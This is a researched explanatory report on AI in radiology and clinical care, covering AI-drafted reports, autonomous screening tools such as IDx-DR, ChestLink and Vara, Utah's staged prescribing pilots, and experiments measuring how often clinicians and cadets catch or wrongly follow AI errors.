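When AI drafts the report, the radiologist gets the most complete answer before deciding. Report drafting is already used on a large scale in the United States, although several of the main products are still experimental. Models owned by Mosaic, a radiology software company, had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations by 22 October 2026, averaging more than 37,000 a day, according to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports*. Radiologists edit and sign the drafts under a research protocol.

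In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to drafting software from Aidoc (2026), Mosaic's AI lab and Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't authorise a product for sale. The FDA has not cleared a2z Radiology AI's CT tool, which is certified in Europe.

An AI-drafted report can include a false finding or omit a real one. A radiologist can check a false finding against the image, but to catch an omission they have to read the whole scan as if there were no draft, which takes up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

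Omissions also seem to be more common than false findings, in radiologists' reports as well as AI ones. In the large chest X-ray study cited by *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers recorded missed findings at a rate of 18.5% for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. The rates for false findings were 11.3% and 9.7%. The software was only slightly worse than the radiologists on both measures.

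AI-drafted reports can save radiologists more time than AI marks on the scan. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which drafts cut reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 seconds to 19.8, while radiologists became better at spotting several conditions. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that made the model. Radiologists probably saved some of that time by dictating less, which is harmless. If they also spent less time looking at the images, they could have missed findings they would otherwise have caught when the draft was wrong, even though they did better on average.

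Some hospitals may keep a second human reviewer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited the AI's drafts, then a senior radiologist revised and finalised the reports. The juniors' reports received slightly better quality scores with AI than without (4.36 compared with 4.12). The senior radiologist could catch errors the juniors had accepted, but this arrangement needs two people for every X-ray.

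The newest results come from the companies themselves. Aidoc asked specialists to review more than 20,000 finished CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had started from an AI draft. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that the specialists found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports that started from a draft and 4.4% of those that didn't. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% with a draft and 4.8% without. These preliminary figures are encouraging because they describe the reports after a radiologist had edited them. They don't show how many errors the drafts contained or how many of those the radiologists removed.

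Mosaic Clinical Technologies instead examined the drafts, running its models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. The models' additional findings increased detection by about 40% on average, according to the company's *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*. Expert panels confirmed the findings without knowing where each one came from. But the panels looked only at cases in which the draft, the original report or both had flagged something, so they could not find disease that both had missed. The original radiologists also never saw a draft, so the comparison can't show whether reading a draft first makes radiologists overlook something they would have noticed alone.

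## Diagnostic systems that report without a clinician

No clinician corrects an autonomous system's individual results, so makers limit the risk by having the software answer one narrow question and send doubtful cases to a person. Systems that report only normal images also need a cautious threshold, so that they report only the clearest cases on their own.

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* shows how to build such an operating point. The researchers used Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a tool designed to find disease, which scores a chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. They subtracted the highest score from 100 and treated the X-ray as normal only if the result was above a threshold. A high score for any one abnormality is therefore enough to keep the X-ray with a radiologist.

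### IDx-DR: a diagnosis in the family doctor's office

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets staff at a family doctor's office do the screening. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks whether they are good enough. If not, the operator retakes them, widening the patient's pupils with drops if necessary. A second algorithm then reports whether the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy. If so, the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

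The FDA authorised IDx's system in April 2018, partly on the results of a trial at ten primary care sites. The trial, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The system's operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images, which three expert readers graded without seeing the software's result. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company from seeing the results until the trial ended.

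Among the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial partly to its stricter reference standard, which picked up disease that couldn't be seen in the photographs the software analyzed.

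IDx-DR gave 581 people an all-clear, and 25 of them, or one in 23, had the disease. These misses are less worrying because the system flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form. People with milder disease may also be diagnosed at their next yearly examination, if they go. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Comparisons across studies are rough, but many of these patients would probably not have been examined otherwise.

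Software that looks only for diabetic damage can miss signs of other eye diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged cup in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software gave six of them an all-clear, though an eye doctor might have noticed the enlargement.

According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Competitors have followed. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a competing system, AEYE-DS, in three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

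### ChestLink: reporting only the normal X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European CE mark in 2022. According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, it sorts chest X-rays into "high confidence normal" and everything else. It can write a report only for the first group, so it never diagnoses a disease by itself.

A Danish team ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients that radiologists had already reported. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) found that the software could have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, which is 28% of them but only 7.8% of all the X-rays. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, ChestLink kept back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) from autonomous reporting. Only one of the ten it missed was critical, a faint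 shadow that suggested pneumonia. The radiologists' original reports had a lower sensitivity, 72.3%, probably in part because routine reports leave out minor changes. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, said in a news release quoted by AuntMinnie that the team could not find a single X-ray on which the software had made "a major mistake".

Even so, ten of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink would have reported as normal without a clinician were abnormal, or one in 13. This happened because 72% of the X-rays in the study were abnormal, so even a system that missed a very small share of them would miss several.

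*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports a test of a similar tool on 522 X-rays, of which only 64 were abnormal. The tool flagged 62 of the abnormal X-rays and cleared 346 of the 458 normal ones. It would therefore have closed 348 X-rays, including two abnormal ones. It missed about 3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with ChestLink's 1%, but its all-clears were far more reliable, with one in 174 wrong. It would also have removed two-thirds of the work, compared with about a twelfth for ChestLink.

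### Vara: how many cancers would go unread

On these numbers, autonomous reading suits groups in which disease is rare, and breast screening is an obvious candidate. Vara's certificate, announced on 2 September 2026, covers only organised screening, not women who come to a clinic with symptoms. At least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the software does not classify as clearly normal.

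PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, gives a rough idea of how many cancers would be missed if radiologists did not read the mammograms the software classifies as normal. In its control group of 201,079 women, the software classified 53% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them. For every 100,000 women screened, the same threshold would leave about 53,000 mammograms unread and miss about 12 cancers that two radiologists would have found, roughly 2% of all the cancers the programme finds.

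In return, radiologists would do about 107,000 fewer readings. PRAIM's radiologists, who could see the "normal" label on screen, found one cancer for every 7,700 of these women. At two readings per woman and 16 seconds per reading, they spent almost 70 hours reading for each cancer found.

The next table compares three thresholds, using invented figures for 100,000 women, 600 of whom have a cancer that radiologists would find. The middle row is close to PRAIM's result.

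| Mammograms closed unread | Cancers left among them | Rate in the unread group | Extra cancers left, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| 50,000 | 12 | 1 in 4,200 | 9, or 1 for every 2,200 extra mammograms closed |
| 70,000 | 30 | 1 in 2,300 | 18, or 1 for every 1,100 extra mammograms closed |

The average cancer rate in the unread group makes a looser threshold look safer than it is. Raising the number of unread mammograms from 50,000 to 70,000 brings the average to one cancer in 2,300, but the rate among the 20,000 added mammograms is one in 1,100. A programme choosing a threshold should use the rate among the added mammograms, shown in the last column.

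It should also count what AI adds elsewhere. PRAIM's radiologists found about 100 more cancers per 100,000 women with AI than without it. If that gain survived, it would far outweigh the loss of 12. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, and that Vara has not named the body that assessed the new mode. The gain might shrink if a programme also cut the remaining mammograms to a single reader.

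Vara's own researchers used to be more cautious. In an earlier study of about 1.2 million German mammograms, they estimated that AI could cut the workload by as much as 70%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. They said an advantage of their approach was that it would do this "without discarding the final oversight of the radiologists".

### What ATMON can and cannot see

Vara gives much of the credit for the certificate to its site monitoring system, ATMON, which it presents as the human oversight that the EU AI Act will require. ATMON tracks each site's operating point, changes in its mammography machines, the health of the software, daily performance signals, the share of women recalled and the share found to have cancer. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site goes back to full reading by radiologists.

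Some faults should show up quickly. If a new machine produced slightly darker images and the software began to classify 70% of mammograms as normal instead of 55%, a monitor could notice the change within days, without knowing whether any of the women had cancer.

A missed cancer gives no such signal. The cancer detection rate should fall, but by too little to notice. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 120 cancers. If a fault makes the software miss six of those, the site finds 114, but the yearly total would often vary by about 11 in either direction by chance alone. Tighter limits would catch the fault sooner, but would also repeatedly send sites with no fault back to full reading.

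The better evidence of missed cancers arrives late, because a woman may find a lump months afterwards or learn of the cancer at her next screening. The Swedish MASAI trial screened its participants between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases*, and its figures for cancers diagnosed between screenings appeared only in 2026. A fault that caused missed cancers could therefore affect several years of screening before anyone measured it. Returning a site to full reading would then protect women screened from that day on, but someone would have to reread the mammograms already cleared.

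Autonomous reading also removes information that has been used to monitor the software. Vara's chief technology officer says that the certificate is based on seven years of tracking every case. For most of that time, radiologists also read the mammograms that the software had labelled normal, so any cancer they found there revealed a software error within days or weeks. That feedback stops when nobody reads those mammograms, unless a programme still has radiologists check some of them.

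No screening programme is known to have adopted the autonomous mode by early December 2026. Vara wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". National guidelines have to allow it first. Italy has moved furthest towards AI triage, but its December 2025 guideline, which Vara calls a landmark, conditionally recommends AI only for deciding whether one or two people read a mammogram.

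### Utah: withdrawing the doctor in stages

Vara's certificate allows a programme to stop reading a whole class of mammograms at once, while Utah is trying a gradual approach with acne treatment. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there of an app that examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The app refers severe acne and certain other cases to a doctor. In the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state says it is not endorsing the technology.

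For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400 or so, the app issues the prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. For later patients, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes less frequent reviews, weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, with monthly samples of at least 10%.

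To move on, Nolla must meet other conditions besides reaching the required number of patients. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the reviewing physicians must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug, for example because of pregnancy. The state must also approve each step.

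These are real conditions, but 100 patients is a small test. A system that doctors would agree with only 93% of the time in the long run has a 29% chance of reaching 95% among 100 patients. The test is even weaker for hard stops, because fewer patients have them. If one patient in 50 has one, the first stage includes about two. A system that misses a fifth of hard stops would catch both 64% of the time.

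The agreement rate may also make the app look better than it is. If physicians see its choice before making their own, some of their agreement will come from anchoring. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. In another Utah pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it proposed in the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The lower rate doesn't prove that Doctronic's software is worse, since renewing a drug for a chronic illness raises harder questions than choosing an acne cream.

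Utah's draft law sets a stricter standard for review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under the November draft, "meaningful review" requires a licensed clinician to evaluate each patient's output before the patient receives it. Only the pilot's first 100 patients get a review that meets this definition.

DERM, a British system that assesses photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer, followed a broadly similar path. Dermatologists at first rechecked the lesions that DERM had judged harmless, and some NHS hospitals later let it discharge those patients without that check. A mistake could be much more serious than in Utah, where Nolla's creams mostly risk redness or peeling, because a patient whom DERM wrongly discharges may have a melanoma.

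### What a sample can detect

Checking a sample does a different job from checking every case. A physician who approves each prescription can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. A physician who reads one in ten afterwards will never see 90% of the mistakes, however skilled and attentive they are. What the sample offers is an estimate of how often the system goes wrong, and its value depends on how common the error is:

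| How often the error occurs | Chance that 100 sampled cases include at least one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 100 of them, they would find an error that affected one patient in 20 almost at once. An error that affected one in 1,000 would harm about one patient a month, and physicians would take ten months on average to find the first case. These figures assume that physicians recognise every error in the prescriptions they check.

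Small samples also detect drift poorly. Suppose the app's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A monthly sample of 100 would then contain four errors on average instead of two. If the state investigated whenever a sample had four or more, it would investigate in 14% of months when nothing had changed, and would miss the doubling in 43% of the months after it happened. Combining several months would make the doubling easier to detect, but more patients would get a wrong prescription in the meantime.

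This may be acceptable for acne creams, because patients can see their own skin, check in every week, and can message a doctor through the app. Many mistakes will therefore be noticed without sampling. Nolla must also report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

A woman whose mammogram the software has wrongly cleared has no such way of noticing. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, radiologists would have to read about 13,000 randomly chosen "normal" mammograms for a 95% chance of including even one of the cancers they would normally find. A large programme could do that, but it could infer almost nothing from one cancer about whether the rate had changed. To estimate the rate with any precision, radiologists would have to read a large share of the mammograms that the software was meant to save them from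 reading.

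## Experiments on how often people catch the machine's errors

To measure how often people catch a machine's errors, researchers need to know which of its outputs were wrong. Hospitals and armed forces often can't tell, because the reviewer's own decision may be the only record to check the machine against. Experimenters therefore choose cases with known answers and include wrong advice, which they usually plant themselves. They can then count how many errors people correct and how many correct outputs they reverse.

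### False suggestions on scans

In the best-known of these experiments in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists wrongly believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

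Wrong suggestions from the AI lowered accuracy most among the least experienced radiologists. Accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

These figures give the two rates in the review formula. The catch rate is how often radiologists chose the right category despite a wrong suggestion, which was 20% for inexperienced, 25% for moderately experienced and 46% for very experienced radiologists. The false override rate is how often they chose a wrong category despite a correct suggestion, which was about 20%, 19% and 18% for the same groups. The fake system was wrong 30% of the time. According to the formula, inexperienced radiologists would raise that error rate to 38% and moderately experienced ones to 36%, while very experienced ones would lower it only to 29%.

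The test counted a neighbouring BI-RADS category as wrong even if it would have led to the same care. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how the same radiologists would have done without one.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used a commercial product and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. They read each scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a normal loop or branch of an artery.

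The three trainees were certain that the falsely marked spots were normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. With the software, they also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three general radiologists were certain in 18 readings without the software and 14 with it, a drop that chance could explain. The three neuroradiologists were certain in 19 readings both with and without it.

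The same software helped the trainees find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the fall was not statistically significant. All three groups read faster with the software. Whether it helped the trainees overall depends on how one weighs a missed aneurysm against an unnecessary scan.

Everyone in the sample without an aneurysm had at least one false mark from the AI, so specificity with AI roughly measures how often readers caught its errors. It was 66% for trainees, 79% for general radiologists and 94% for specialists. These rates are much higher than those for mammograms, probably in part because it is easier to decide whether a marked spot is an aneurysm than to choose an exact category. With only three readers in each group, one unusually careful reader could change a figure noticeably.

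A reader may follow a wrong mark without believing it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they doubted, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. An experiment that records only the final decision would count this as automation bias.

The Munich study provides little evidence about errors of omission, because the software marked something on every scan. Many readers assumed that a commercial product would be tuned to miss very little, and weren't much concerned about aneurysms it might overlook. Readers who assume this have little reason to search an unmarked scan carefully.

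### Doctors given faulty advice by a chatbot

A language model's wrong diagnosis can come with reasons, which may make the error harder to spot than a wrong mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

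Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

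Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations given to the second group were sound. If that group did as well as the first on the sound cases, it got only about 62% of the flawed cases right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so physicians who read a wrong recommendation probably reached the right diagnosis even less often.

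The trial measured what physicians do when they encounter an error, and the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The age of the model, ChatGPT-4o, therefore matters less than it would if the model had produced the errors, though a newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below it. The review also says that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this must mean the odds unless the professionals were originally right less than 10% of the time. Multiplying the odds by ten would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% to 91%.

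In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal with a numerical rating of the recommendation, averaged from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

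This suggests that some physicians followed wrong advice because they had no warning, rather than because they couldn't recognise the error. But both groups received flawed recommendations, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The result also depends on the other models detecting the planted errors. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

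### When good advice goes unused

People also lose accuracy by ignoring a machine that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example, a trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model scored higher by itself.

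Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found something similar in a much larger experiment, in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect".

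An invented example shows how neglecting the AI's advice can leave a radiologist with AI doing no better than AI alone. A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of one to four. The AI flags the X-ray, and such flags are nine times as likely when pneumonia is present as when it is absent. If the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, the flag should raise the odds to nine to four, a probability of 69%. But suppose the radiologist gives the flag too little weight, treating it as only three times as likely when pneumonia is present. The odds then rise only to three to four, or 43%, and the radiologist reports no pneumonia, although the flag was more likely right than wrong.

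*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data to calculate how much AI improved the radiologists' accuracy. Averaged over 15 findings, such as pneumonia and rib fractures, their accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, so AI removed only about one error in 19. An "error" means a disagreement with the average opinion of five expert radiologists, who may have been wrong about some X-rays.

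Individual effects also varied widely around the average. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited.

This may not contradict the mammogram and aneurysm studies, in which experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, because experienced radiologists may also gain less when the AI is right. In Munich, the trainees were the most easily misled but also found many more aneurysms with the software, while the specialists' results hardly changed. Experience could therefore affect how a radiologist responds to correct and incorrect advice without predicting how much the AI helps overall.

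Martin's explanation also includes calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time has no gap between the two. Someone equally accurate but 99% confident may dismiss advice they need. Radiologists gained more from AI if they had a smaller gap than others with similar accuracy, or if they were less accurate than others with a similar gap.

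Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a percentage point more with AI, roughly as much as the average gain from using it. The finding is fragile because it was not statistically significant with two other measures of confidence, or in a subset of 140 radiologists that Martin also tested. It also doesn't establish that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

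Automation bias and automation neglect can occur in the same group, and even the same person. A radiologist might accept a wrong "normal" result on an easy-looking image and reject a correct flag on another image because it contradicts a firm first impression. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as part of their evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to act on them, and again when discussing synergy between people and AI. They conclude that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

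### Friend or foe in ten seconds

The main military experiment was first run as a survey of civilians. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants did the aircraft task later given to the West Point cadets, and the researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

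People with the least background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, switched their answers after AI advice in about 20% of trials. The rate rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

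The curve counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures how much people relied on the advice, not automation bias. Respondents got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, so taking advice was often sensible. There is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at West Point in 2025 and took their civilian comparison group from this sample. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

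Subtracting the adjusted figures from 100% doesn't give the catch rate, because some participants had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the experiment were equally good, then out of 100 trials with wrong advice they started with the right answer in 77 and abandoned it in about eight, so their catch rate was about 69%. By the same method, civilians started with the right answer in 52 trials and abandoned it in about 18, so their catch rate was about 34%.

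By this estimate, cadets abandoned about one in nine of their correct answers and civilians about one in three. The true catch rates are probably lower for both groups, because the practice rounds had no time limit while the experiment allowed ten seconds or less.

The study doesn't give a usable figure for how often people rejected correct advice from the machine, because its rate of about 45% seems to include people who already agreed with the machine.

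Other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. The cadets volunteered, and fewer than half of the 529 invited finished the survey. The civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little since then. This is less convincing for the people they compared, who were all 25 or younger with some university education, a group likely to have taken up AI early. Still, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' background in AI, so the three-year difference probably doesn't explain all of it.

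The time limit put participants under some pressure, but far less than combat would, because nobody was in danger and a wrong answer harmed no one. Participants also worked alone, whereas colleagues' reports influenced the officers on the *Vincennes* more than the ship's computer did.

The experiment couldn't test errors of omission either, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore doesn't show whether an operator would notice a threat the machine had failed to report. This is a serious gap for target review. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, and the lack of a warning could have reassured them.

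### From the laboratory to the hospital

Researchers plant errors much more often than reviewers usually meet them at work. The fake mammogram system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the flawed chatbot, the aircraft adviser and the aneurysm software were each wrong in about half of theirs. Researchers need frequent errors because otherwise they would have to pay radiologists to read thousands of images to observe a few mistakes.

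*Augmentation or erosion?* therefore cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice. Under the review formula, if very experienced radiologists kept the same two rates while checking a machine that erred in only 2% of cases, their review would raise the error rate to about 18%, which is hardly believable for a working hospital. The false override rate comes from a task in which the radiologist had to choose an exact category, and it would probably be much lower for the simpler decision of whether to recall a woman.

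Catch rates are likely to change too, though the direction is harder to predict. People who meet an error every few cases may become suspicious of the machine and check more. When errors are rare, people have less reason to check, and the experiments on visual search suggest that they would also miss a larger share of the errors. But a radiologist with a real patient may take more care than a volunteer, and can often consult older scans or a colleague.

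Disease is also usually more common in experiments than in ordinary practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied the effect of this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They asked radiologists to read a set of screening mammograms, first without AI and then with it. Half the women in the set had cancer, compared with only a few in every 1,000 in ordinary screening. A radiologist who finds cancer in half the images will probably be quicker to suspect it in the next one, with or without AI.

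*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out a further weakness in experiments on chatbots. Most randomised trials use written cases, which give the doctor the relevant facts from the beginning. In a consultation, advice may arrive while the doctor is still asking questions. A wrong suggestion could then influence what the doctor asks next, and so what evidence is available to correct it.

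Hospital records avoid these problems but rarely show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied software that looks for blood clots in the lungs at eight sites of an American hospital system. Their data include 62,915 scans that 187 radiologists signed after the software arrived. The software flagged about one scan in nine. Radiologists rejected 16% of the flags and diagnosed a clot in about 1.8% of the scans that the software had cleared. Each kind of disagreement occurred roughly 1,000 times.

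The radiologists clearly did not approve everything, but the share of flags they rejected fell from about 30% in the first year to about 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could be because the radiologists learned that the software was usually right or because they began to defer to it.

A hospital can't tell from the rejection rate alone how many of the machine's errors its radiologists catch. Suppose that, of every 100 flags, 15 are false and the hospital's records show that radiologists rejected 12. If all 12 were false alarms, the radiologists caught 80% of the errors and dismissed no real clots. If six were false alarms and six were real clots, they caught only 40% of the errors and dismissed 7% of the correct flags.

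Individual radiologists also varied, from some who rejected half the flags to others who accepted nearly all of them. The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while both those who did it rarely and those who did it often agreed with about 81%. Those who did it rarely may have been ignoring the alerts, and those who did it often may have been checking them, so the same agreement rate could reflect very different work.

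Follow-up scans don't establish whether the radiologist or the software was right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't flagged, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in just over half of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

A hospital can better estimate how often radiologists catch the software's errors by having experts judge the cases where the two disagree. In Northwell Health's comparison, the software was right in 23% of these disagreements. But this method misses the cases in which the radiologist accepted the software's mistake. To find those, the experts would also have to recheck a sample of the cases where the two agreed.

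### The rates side by side

| People and task | How often the machine was wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% of suggestions | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% of suggestions | 25% | 19% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 30% of suggestions | 46% | 18% |
| Trainees, brain aneurysms | Half the scans | About 66% | 0% |
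| General radiologists, brain aneurysms | Half the scans | About 79% | About 3% |
| Neuroradiologists, brain aneurysms | Half the scans | About 94% | About 3% |
| AI-trained physicians, written cases | Half the cases | About 62%, estimated | About 10% |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | About half the trials | About 69%, estimated | Unknown |
| Comparable civilians, aircraft | About half the trials | About 34%, estimated | Unknown |
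| Radiologists at work, blood clots in the lungs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Officers reviewing targets in war | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The three mammogram rows can be compared with one another, as can the three aneurysm rows and the two aircraft rows, but comparisons between studies are much less reliable. For example, the results don't show that cadets are better at catching errors than very experienced radiologists, because the cadets chose between two answers and would have caught half of the machine's errors by guessing at random.

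Some of the figures also depend on assumptions. The false override rates for aneurysms are based on the assumption that the software marked all 12 real ones. The 10% for physicians is the share of cases in which those given error-free advice still chose a wrong leading diagnosis, but some of these physicians may never have looked at the advice.

Researchers also define errors differently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Someone who rejects the suggestion but chooses another wrong answer has resisted the bias by that definition, but has failed to catch the error under the rule used here for mammograms. Both rules are reasonable, but the mammogram rule is more relevant to a patient.

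Data from real use are scarce in medicine and almost absent in war. The two large mammography studies, PRAIM and MASAI, recorded how often radiologists rejected the software's warnings, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes. Kahn and colleagues write that evidence on how militaries actually interact with AI "remains limited". They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population.

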